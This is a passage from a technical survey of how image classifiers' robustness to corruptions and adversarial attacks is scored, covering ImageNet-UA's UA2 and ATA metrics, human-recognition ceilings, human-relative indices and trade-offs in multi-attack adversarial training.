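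Dai and colleagues use the same reference networks to put all 180 attacks on one scale of difficulty. The strength $s(P)$ of an attack is the error rate of the ResNet-18 trained against it, so two attacks count as equally hard if their specially trained networks make equally many errors. A further score, the stability constant, looks for sudden drops between attacks of similar strength:

$$\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

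Here $P_1$ is an attack the defender knew about during training, $P_2$ is any other attack, and their strengths differ by no more than 3 points. If a network is 65% accurate on a known attack and 20% accurate on an unknown one whose strength differs by 1 point, the ratio is 45.

Published values of this constant are often far larger. The network with the best average CR has a constant of 1,901. If accuracy and strength are in the same units, as the definition implies, the two attacks that produced this value differ in strength by at most 100/1,901, or about 0.05 points. Random variation between training runs could easily exceed that. The constant may still detect real weaknesses, but its exact size probably depends on how close the two strength estimates happened to be.

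ImageNet-UA forbids defenders to train on the test attacks, while MultiRobustBench allows it and lists the share of attacks each network saw in training, which was 8.84% for the top-ranked network. MultiRobustBench can therefore include defences that train against several norm-bounded attacks, but part of their score then comes from attacks they were trained to resist.

### UA2 and plain accuracy

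The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA dropped ATA altogether. Each attack has three listed budgets, called low, medium and high, and the score at one of these levels is the plain average of accuracy over the eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

Kaufmann and colleagues mainly report results at the medium level, where they had people check that the images were still recognisable. The three budgets for Snow, for example, are 10, 15 and 25, and those for JPEG are 1/255, 3/255 and 6/255. The budgets no longer increase by a common factor. From low to high, the budget grows 6-fold for JPEG but only 2.3-fold for Glitch.

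UA2 is much simpler. A score of 20 means that the network was right 20% of the time, and that meaning doesn't change when better defences appear. Adding an attack also requires no training. Computing ATA for all nineteen attacks at six budgets on the full ImageNet would have taken 114 training runs. ImageNet has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-100, so if each run takes ten times as long, the total is more than 200,000 hours on the older hardware. This would be a good reason for the change, though Kaufmann and colleagues don't give it.

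With UA2, the attacks are no longer comparable in strength. The table shows accuracy at the medium budgets for four networks, three of them adversarially trained.

| Network | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Average of all eight (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 14.3% | 46.2% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 52.6% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (5) | 39.7% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
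| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.0% |

From the two ResNet-50 rows alone, we can't tell whether Kaleidoscope at this budget is nearly impossible to resist or whether these forms of training just don't help against it. We could have used ATA to distinguish the two. DINOv2's score suggests that the attack can be resisted, although this depends on how well PGD searched for distortions against that network.

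An attack on which two networks both score close to zero can't affect their order, which depends on the other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude from the two ResNet-50 results that L2 training gives more unforeseen robustness than L∞ training. But the whole difference in UA2 comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. The conclusion may still be right, since Kang and colleagues had earlier found L2 training better against every attack type except L∞, over wide ranges of budgets. The two networks' UA2 scores add little to that evidence, though.

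Testing at a single budget can also hide how the effect of training changes with the size of the distortion. In the 2020 work, Kaufmann and colleagues found that training against L∞ typically helped against small distortions of another type and hurt against larger ones. A network may therefore gain accuracy at the medium budget and lose it at the high one. Reporting the separate low and high scores would show this. Researchers can't calculate a UAR from the older ATA tables, because those used 100 classes, other budgets and attacks that aimed at one particular wrong label.

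### Recent scoring methods

Both approaches are still in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, lists MultiRobustBench as a benchmark for multiple attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares its training method with others by average CR, taking the other methods' results from the official leaderboard. It tests four architectures, including ResNet-18 and the much wider WRN-28-10. Using ResNet-18 results as the common divisor makes these scores comparable, but a larger network can score higher because of its size as well as its training.

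*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead reports plain accuracy on twelve attacks, eight of them the core attacks of ImageNet-UA. It also reports the average and the union, which is the share of images that a network labels correctly under all twelve. One network trained against L2 attacks had a clean accuracy of 90.04%, an average of 46.03% and a union of only 0.51%. Snow lowered its accuracy to 89.3%, while Kaleidoscope lowered it to 12.76%. The average gives these two attacks equal weight, although Snow at that strength hardly tests the network. The union has the opposite problem, since the strongest attacks nearly determine it.

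*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that researchers should report a curve of accuracy against budget instead of accuracy at one budget. It computes the curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on each image. For example, if the smallest successful changes for five images had sizes 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9, accuracy would be 40% at a budget of 3 and 20% at a budget of 6. One search per image therefore gives accuracy at every budget, but the curve is an estimate because the search may miss smaller changes.

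The paper covers only $L_p$ attacks. A curve avoids choosing a few budgets for each attack, but its horizontal axis is still in that attack's own units, so a curve for Fog can't be laid over one for L∞. A designer could use ATA as a common axis, plotting a network's accuracy under each attack against the ATA at the same budget. Network P, for example, would have an accuracy of 50% at the budget where Gabor's ATA is 66.2%. The curve for Fog would stop at an ATA of 64.7%, showing that nobody had tested stronger fog, which readers can't see from an average over six budgets.

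## Setting severity by what people can recognise

The most direct way to check that a corruption preserves an image's label is to show people the distorted image and ask what it is. Designers use the answers either to limit severity to levels at which people still recognise the class, or to plot human accuracy against severity and compare a classifier's accuracy with it. Both uses require people to recognise what an image shows, whereas participants in the study of LPIPS budgets only had to notice a change.

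### A human check on ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still label the attacked images in ImageNet-UA at the medium budgets. Four paid online raters chose a class for each image from a list, and the majority vote was used as the answer. Raters were told that one of the labels was present. They could also mark an image as too corrupted, but were asked to avoid this unless necessary. They could look up unfamiliar classes on the web, and they took about four seconds per image on average.

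| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

The published average for attacked images is 91.2%, 4.2 points below the result for clean images. However, the eight figures average 90.8%. Including the clean images gives about 91.3%, so the published average may include them by mistake. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per row. If so, a result near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and most of the differences between attacks could be chance. Glitch is clearly worse than the others and leaves about one image in six too damaged to label.

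A classifier that was right on exactly the same images as the raters would have a UA2 of about 91 and an accuracy of about 80% on Glitch. The best network in the paper has a UA2 of 27.7, and no network in its main results scores above 23.8% on Glitch. Images the raters got wrong therefore account for only a small part of today's low scores. They would matter more if networks came close to the raters' accuracy, because two networks scoring 78% and 80% on Glitch might differ only in how well they guess on unreadable images.

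The ceiling at the high budgets is unknown, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not name the network they attacked to make the images. Attacked images often look less distorted when the network is undefended, so if they used such a network, the ceiling for a well-defended one may be lower than 91%.

### Small changes that alter the label

Glitch can hide an object, but a distortion can also turn one object into another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this to handwritten digits from MNIST within common L∞ budgets. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the nearest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts that don't change which digit it is, and used it to build an altered image within the budget. The researchers also altered some images by hand. An alteration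 succeeded if 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

| L∞ budget (0-to-1 scale) | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another version of the attack limits how many pixels may change instead of how much they may change. In that version, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

These images undermine the usual worst-case test, which counts any change of answer within the budget as an error. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give an image, with ⊥ for "no recognisable digit". The smallest change that turns $x$ into a different digit has size

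$$\varepsilon^{*}(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|:\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

If the budget is larger than $\varepsilon^{*}(x)$, the test includes an image that shows a different digit but still requires the old label, so a classifier that always agreed with people would fail on it. The handmade images show that this applies to 88% of digits at a budget of 0.4. If the sample is typical, such a classifier could score at most about 12% at that budget and about 74% at a budget of 0.3.

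Higher scores are possible, but only for classifiers that ignore changes they should respond to. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched the human ones on 60% of the images altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by the handmade one. The guarantee is valid, but it requires the network to keep labelling some images as 3 after they have been changed into a 5.

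An L∞ budget of 0.3 is far larger than the 4/255 (about 0.016) common on ImageNet, so the MNIST results do not transfer directly to photographs. But similar changes are possible in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple through a change with an L2 size of only 19. The slight brightening that left a photograph easy to recognise was about twice that size. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks already resisted fairly large norm-bounded changes, and they expect the same problem on other tasks once networks become more robust.

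Replacing the norm with a better distance will not completely solve the problem. If a distance always placed two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every new image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Measures such as SSIM or LPIPS can still help set budgets, but people need to check the labels.

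### Attacked photographs that people misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within a commonly used budget, L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, can change an image's correct label. They trained a very large network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Under AutoAttack, it correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images, the best result at the time, and got 2,629 wrong.

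Three members of the research team then labelled those 2,629 images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, did the same task. Afterwards, the three people labelled the clean versions. Each did much worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, by 25% on average.

People's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be at most 90.46%, which assumes they would have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right. This corresponds to about 64% accuracy on the images that fooled the network, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

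Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence, a requirement meant to exclude lucky guesses. They classed 727 images as invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

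A classifier that was right on every valid image and wrong on every invalid one would score 92.7%. To correct for this, Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimated human score to 96.46%. They looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so the correction could only raise its score. The bias is probably small: if another 500 images were invalid but the network had got them right, removing them too would lower its score only to 78.3%.

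Each network needs its own correction, which is the larger difficulty. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily, so the ceiling should fall as defences improve. A list of invalid images made for one network is therefore unreliable for the next, and new raters would have to look at the new images.

The estimate of about 90% also needs to be confirmed with more people, since all three human labellers belonged to the team. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit by training networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, fitting a formula to the results, and projecting that accuracy would level off near 90%. The two figures may agree partly by coincidence, but both make it unlikely that 100% accuracy at this budget is a sensible goal.

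### Human accuracy as a scale

A ceiling divides settings into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a scale also compares the settings below it. Suppose people and a classifier have these accuracies on the same images (the numbers are invented):

| Noise σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 92% | 85% | 60% | 30% |
| Classifier | 92% | 85% | 65% | 25% | 10% |

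| Blur radius in pixels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 91% | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Classifier | 88% | 75% | 50% | 40% | 15% |

People are right 60% of the time at a noise σ of 0.40 and at a blur radius of 12, so a designer can treat these settings as equally severe. The classifier scores 25% under the noise and 40% under the blur. It is 35 points behind people on noise and 20 points behind on blur, so noise is its greater weakness at this severity. Comparing the classifier with people removes an ambiguity in ImageNet-C, where a high Corruption Error on frosted glass blur could come from either a weak network or unreadable images.

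A designer can use the same curves to set a maximum severity. If people must be right at least 90% of the time, the strongest acceptable settings in the tables are a σ of 0.10 and a radius of 4.

### Measuring people in the laboratory

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports human results for 17 sets of distorted or altered images. Twelve of the sets apply a distortion such as noise or blur at several strengths, so they give curves like those above. The other five, which have no severity levels, contain sketches, silhouettes, outlines, photographs in the style of paintings, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

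The procedure closely follows experiments that Geirhos and others published in 2018. An observer sat in a darkened chamber, 107 cm from a calibrated screen, and saw an image about 5.6 cm wide for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern, called a mask, then replaced it. The observer chose one of 16 broad categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The short display and the mask limit how much the brain can keep processing the image, which makes people more comparable to networks that process an image in a single pass. To test the networks on the same task, the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories.

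The experiments involved 90 observers and 85,120 trials. In 2018, different observers had seen different images, which was enough to measure average accuracy but not to compare mistakes. The new experiments showed several observers the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared these people with 52 networks. Two networks trained on very large datasets were more accurate than people on average across the 17 image sets, and the best networks did better than people on most individual sets. But the networks made different mistakes from people. The researchers measured this with error consistency (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance.

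Chance agreement can be very high. Suppose a person and a network each classify 95% of images correctly and never get the same image wrong. They then agree on 90% of images, all of which both get right. Two unrelated observers with these accuracies would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so κ is slightly negative, at (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

People had a higher average error consistency with one another than any network had with people. Noisy Student, the network with the highest average accuracy, ranked eighth from the bottom of the 52 networks on error consistency. So at a severity where people and a network both score 60%, they may recognise quite different images.

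### Visually continuous corruption robustness

Even a careful laboratory curve has gaps between its severity levels. The same parameter value can also affect two photographs differently, since extra brightness may reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* addresses both problems by sampling settings from a continuous range and measuring the visible change in each image separately. The measure is based on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a computed score that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains:

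$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}).$$

A value of 0 means no loss of visual quality, and 1 means that the distortion has destroyed all visual information. The test then works as follows:

1. Draw a photograph and a parameter value at random, apply the corruption and compute $\Delta_v$.
2. Group the resulting images by $\Delta_v$.
3. Record the accuracy of people or a classifier in each group.
4. Fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ that never rises as the visible change $v$ increases.
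5. Compute the area under the curve, $\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$, which is the visually continuous corruption robustness (VCR).

The area weights every degree of visible change equally, so it includes degrees that ImageNet-C barely covers. Under Gaussian noise, for example, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a $\Delta_v$ below 0.5. Such gaps can change a ranking. One ResNet-50 trained on restyled images scored higher than another version of the same method on ImageNet-C's noise, but lower on VCR.

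Two further scores compare a classifier's curve $s_m$ with the human curve $s_h$. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) subtracts only the parts of the range in which people are ahead, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures only the parts in which the classifier is ahead:

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,s_h-s_m)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h\,dv},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,s_m-s_h)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_m\,dv}.$$

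Suppose the range has three equal parts with these invented accuracies:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| Classifier | 90% | 72% | 66% | 76% |

People lead by 6 points in the light part and 18 in the medium part, which averages 8 points over the whole range, so HMRI is 1 − 8/82, or about 0.90. The classifier leads by 6 points in the heavy part, which averages 2 points over the whole range, so MRSI is 2/76, or about 0.03. The overall averages, 82% for people and 76% for the classifier, don't show the classifier's lead on heavy distortion.

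The researchers collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images and 50,000 on clean ones from 7,718 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They covered 14 corruptions, and again used 16 categories and showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, but three were more accurate than people at a $\Delta_v$ above 0.85. The gap was largest for blur. Under median blur, for example, a standard ResNet-50 had an area of 0.532 and an HMRI of 0.635. It never outperformed people, so the human area must be 0.532/0.635, or about 0.84.

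VIF is suitable for measuring changes such as noise, blur and contrast but not geometric ones such as warping, so this method leaves out corruptions like Elastic.

### Turning human performance into requirements

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) had earlier used the same measure of visible change to write requirements for vision systems. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, they argue that a change in an image that doesn't affect people's decisions should not affect a machine's decisions either. They showed images to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. They set the limit of what people tolerate at the $\Delta_v$ where human accuracy first fell significantly below its level on the original images.

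| Distortion of ImageNet photographs | Tolerated $\Delta_v$ |
|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 |
| Shift of the red, green and blue values | 0.82 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 |

Equal values of $\Delta_v$ don't mean equal difficulty for people. A $\Delta_v$ of 0.7 is harmless for defocus blur but well past the threshold for colour jitter. $\Delta_v$ is useful for placing images along a curve, but each distortion needs its own human curve. The threshold also depends on the images. For JPEG compression, it falls from 0.94 on ImageNet to 0.60 on the small images of CIFAR-10.

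Hu and colleagues require a classifier to be at least as accurate on distorted images within the tolerated range as on the originals. A classifier can meet this requirement and still make many errors. In an illustration in the paper, a ResNet-50 meets it with an accuracy of only one third on both the original and the brightened images. A program that always answered "car" would also meet it. A second requirement compares the classifier's answers before and after distortion, so it can be checked without labels, but the same program would meet that too.

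The statistical test is stricter for machines than for people. Let $\Delta m$ be the estimated drop in accuracy and σ its standard error. A classifier passes only if

$$\Delta m+1.645\,\sigma\le 0.$$

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the accuracy drop was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, which gives 0.0145, so the network failed. It would have failed even with no drop, because to pass it had to be about one percentage point more accurate on the noisy images than on the clean ones. People, however, counted as unaffected until the data showed a significant drop.

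The human threshold also depends on how much data the researchers collect. If people are right 95% of the time on original images, a fall to about 91% is statistically significant with 100 answers per group, but a fall to 94.6% is significant with 10,000. Recruiting more participants would therefore tend to shrink the tolerated range of distortion, even if their eyesight were the same. A better approach would be to fix the acceptable loss in advance, for example at 2 percentage points, and apply it to both people and machines.

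### Viewing time and the number of choices

The ImageNet-UA raters took about four seconds per image, twenty times as long as Geirhos and colleagues and Hu and colleagues displayed images in their experiments. Longer viewing can change people's answers. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacked images made with ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is limited. People may misread attacked images made with robust networks however long they look.

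To check that a label still holds, people should have as much time as they want, because the purpose is to find out whether the image still contains the evidence for it. If the image were shown for only 200 milliseconds, some images that people could recognise on a second look would be rejected. Such a short display is better suited to comparing people with networks that process an image in one pass, but a network that beats people in this test has only exceeded what they can recognise at first glance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe the best networks as exceeding "human feedforward performance".

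The number of choices affects the result in two ways. One is guessing. If a person recognises a share $r$ of the images and guesses evenly among $k$ classes on the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$r+\frac{1-r}{k}.$$

When $r$ is 60%, accuracy is 80% with two categories ("car" and "not car"), 62.5% with 16 and almost exactly 60% with 1,000. A designer who wants to compare human curves from different experiments should first remove the effect of the number of categories.

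People also need less detail to recognise broad categories. They may still see that a blurred terrier is a dog when they can no longer tell its breed. Human accuracy with 16 categories therefore doesn't establish that ImageNet's original labels, many of which are breeds, still apply to the distorted images. Translating a network's answers into the same 16 categories makes the comparison fair, but it also means testing the network on an easier task than the one it was trained for.

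### Crowd workers and laboratory observers

Geirhos and colleagues prefer to test a small number of people in a laboratory, where they can control the timing to the millisecond, calibrate the screen, fix the viewing distance, test everyone's eyesight and avoid distractions such as childcare. Each of their observers completed about 950 trials on average. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness*, participants gave only about 16 answers each on average, but the sample was 86 times as large. That study used a large sample so that a few unusual observers could not distort its estimate for the average person, and it excluded participants who failed qualification or attention checks.

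Poor screens and distracted participants tend to lower human accuracy, which makes networks look better by comparison. The crowd study still found a larger gap between people and networks than Geirhos and colleagues did, so careless participants are unlikely to explain the difference. The definition of HMRI may explain part of it, because a network reaches 1 only if it matches or beats people at every degree of distortion, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared averages. The two studies also used different distortions and networks.

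Combining several people's answers raises accuracy further. If four raters are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and settle ties with a coin toss, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. Combining answers suits a check on labels, which only needs to show that the picture contains enough evidence to identify the object. But the 91.2% for ImageNet-UA comes from combined answers, so it isn't comparable with the 90.46% of Bartoldson and colleagues, which is an average over individuals.

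Human data is also missing for many distortions. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, needed human accuracy curves for 11 image transformations used in training. They found no suitable data for four of them, and for several others they used the curve of a related transformation, such as the contrast curve for brightness. Curves computed from a network's accuracy or from image similarity were poor substitutes. For rotation, they differed considerably from the human curves and from each other, and no similarity measure matched the human or network results across all the transformations.

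Borrowing human results from one distortion for another is safer when experiments have shown that the two affect people in the same way. In the crowd study, the human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur, so one human experiment could serve for each group. Networks still need testing on each distortion separately, because most of them performed better on heavy uniform noise than on heavy Gaussian noise.

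### Whether a machine should match people

A distortion can hide an object or change it into something else, and the original label stays correct only in the first case. A ship in thick fog is still a ship, even if nobody can see it. A classifier that identifies the ship has done better than people, so human accuracy is not an upper limit for this kind of distortion. But if an attack has turned a 3 into a clear 5, the old label is wrong, and the usual test counts the mistaken answer "3" as correct.

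A designer can therefore have good reasons to test random noise, blur or weather at severities beyond what people can recognise. The three networks that outperformed people in heavy Gaussian noise would have shown no such advantage in a suite that stopped at the human limit. The risk of going further is that a network may guess from the background, and designers can't use human answers to tell such guesses from real recognition of the object. Optimised attacks need a stricter human check, because the search may find images of another class.

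Hu and colleagues treat human performance as a minimum for machines that take over tasks from people, such as driving. That is reasonable, but their experiments measure only what people can recognise after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds, whereas a driver who can't make out a sign in the fog can slow down and look again.

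## What the suites show about generalisation

A deployed classifier will encounter distortions it was not trained on. Test suites can measure how well robustness carries over from training augmentations to unseen corruptions, from known attacks to unforeseen ones, and from synthetic corruptions to real photographs.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation is still a dominant way to improve corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). To keep the test fair, researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of training. Mintun and colleagues showed that this may not be enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on a single type of simple alteration, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen. Geometric alterations such as shifts helped considerably, while colour alterations didn't help at all. The training method overlaid several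 altered copies of each image, and overlapping copies of a shifted photograph look much like blur.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues reused the description $f(t)$ from their work on ImageNet-C-bar, the average change that a distortion $t$ makes to a network's last hidden layer. For an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$, the minimal sample distance (MSD) is

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

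where $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the scheme. Only the alteration closest to the corruption counts, however rare it is in training.

An experiment with known corruptions supports this choice. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low unless the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. To use invented numbers, suppose impulse noise has the description (10, 0) and motion blur (0, 10). A mixture with 5% impulse noise has an average description of (0.5, 9.5), which is 13.4 away from impulse noise, hardly closer than pure motion blur at 14.1. But its MSD is about zero because some of its alterations are impulse noise. MSD therefore correctly predicts a low error, whereas the distance between averages would predict a high one.

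The main experiment covered all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and test error was above 0.6, so networks whose training images were closer to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the hidden layer represents it poorly.

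Variety could explain part of the correlation. A scheme with more kinds of alteration is more likely to produce something close to any given corruption, and it may also make a network more robust in general. But variety can't easily explain why geometric alterations helped with motion blur when colour alterations did not. MSD also depends on how closely particular alterations resemble particular corruptions. Adding solarisation, which creates bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur.

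Published augmentation methods follow the same trend. Patch Gaussian, for example, adds Gaussian noise to square patches of an image and has a low MSD to the noise corruptions. Its success on noise is therefore weak evidence that it would help with an unfamiliar distortion. Still, some methods beat the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar, which Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike ImageNet-C, so these methods don't gain only from resembling the original suite.

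*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar limit with semi-transparent geometric masks laid over photographs. The researchers fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks with masks on half of the training images. The networks generalised to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks with new colours. In a separate test with ten classes, six people named more than 93% of objects correctly even when the masks were twice as opaque as those in training.

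### Larger budgets in adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for one attack, and ImageNet-UA measures how much of that protection extends to others. Kang and colleagues, who built the 2020 version of the suite, scored networks by UAR, their accuracy relative to that of networks trained against the same attack, and by mUAR, the average UAR over six unforeseen attacks. These are results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, with budgets on the 0-to-255 scale:

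| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Raising the L∞ budget from 8 to 16 increases UAR against L∞ from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowers mUAR from 42.2 to 37.5. A researcher who tested only L∞ attacks would choose the larger budget and get a network that does worse on average against unforeseen attacks.

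Kang and colleagues suggest that the network fits L∞ distortions at the expense of generalisation. Lower clean accuracy could also account for much of the decline in mUAR. Clean accuracy falls by 5.3 points, and if accuracy fell by the same amount at each attack's three mildest budgets and nowhere else, mUAR would drop by about 4 points. Under L2 training, however, raising the budget from 1,200 to 4,800 lowers clean accuracy by 14 points, and mUAR still rises by 3.7. The larger L2 budgets must therefore improve resistance to some unforeseen attacks enough to outweigh the loss of clean accuracy, while the larger L∞ budgets do not.

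L2 training at a budget of 1,200 beats L∞ training at 8 on both clean accuracy and mUAR, so its higher mUAR doesn't come from sacrificing clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, L2 training greatly raises UAR against every attack in the suite except Fog. But even the best mUAR, 50.7, is far below what training against a known attack can achieve, since the best UARs against individual attacks are all above 80.

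Augmentation without any attacks also gives some protection. AugMix raised an ordinary ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy, but it did not help against the JPEG attack, where UAR stayed at 1.8. Training a larger network, ResNeXt-101, on about a billion images raised its mUAR only from 13.4 to 19.0.

### Training against several attacks

Kang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation by training against more than one attack. They attacked each training image in two ways and kept the version with the higher loss. Combining L∞ and L2 attacks doubled the computation but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

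Training against other combinations of attacks worked less well than training against a single attack. A network trained only against L1, at a budget of 306,000, had a UAR of 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. With L∞ attacks of size 8 added to the training, the scores fell to 62 and 44, so the second network was less robust to L∞ even though it had trained against it. The first network did better on both, which rules out an unavoidable conflict between the two kinds of robustness and means the joint training must have failed to find a solution that the same architecture allows.

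*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that some conflicts between robustness to different perturbations are unavoidable in an artificial task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with a fixed probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is a small number proportional to $1/\sqrt d$.

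Take $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. A single weak feature says almost nothing about the class, but the sum of all of them has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The two kinds of feature have opposite weaknesses:

- An L∞ attack of size $2\eta=0.06$ can move every weak feature from a mean of 0.03 to −0.03, which reverses the evidence from their sum, but it can't change the sign of $x_0$.
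- An L1 attack with a total budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

No classifier can resist both attacks. After the L∞ attack, an example of class +1 has the strong feature of its own class and weak features typical of class −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the L1 attack flips its strong feature. Any classifier that labels one correctly will therefore mislabel the other, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is the error rate of always answering "+1".

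Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts. In their model, the features form a grid, and the rotation and shift attack can hide the strong feature by moving it to any of $N$ positions. The average error over the two attacks is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$, so when $N$ is large, a classifier with low error on one attack must have high error on the other. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N=49$.

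The theorem depends on the budgets, because an L1 attack limited to less than 1 could not change the sign of $x_0$, and the conflict would disappear. Real photographs also contain many more useful features than this task does. Tramèr and Boneh accept that such simple cases do not necessarily show that the problem is inevitable in practice.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 found a milder trade-off. In the following table, a network counts as correct on an image only if it resists both attacks. The "no trade-off" column gives the lower accuracy of two separate networks, each trained and tested on a different one of the attacks. The last column gives the jointly trained network's accuracy against an attacker who can also mix the two attacks.

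| Attacks | Trained on L∞ only | Trained on both | No trade-off | Trained on both, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ and L1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| L∞ and rotation with shift | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |

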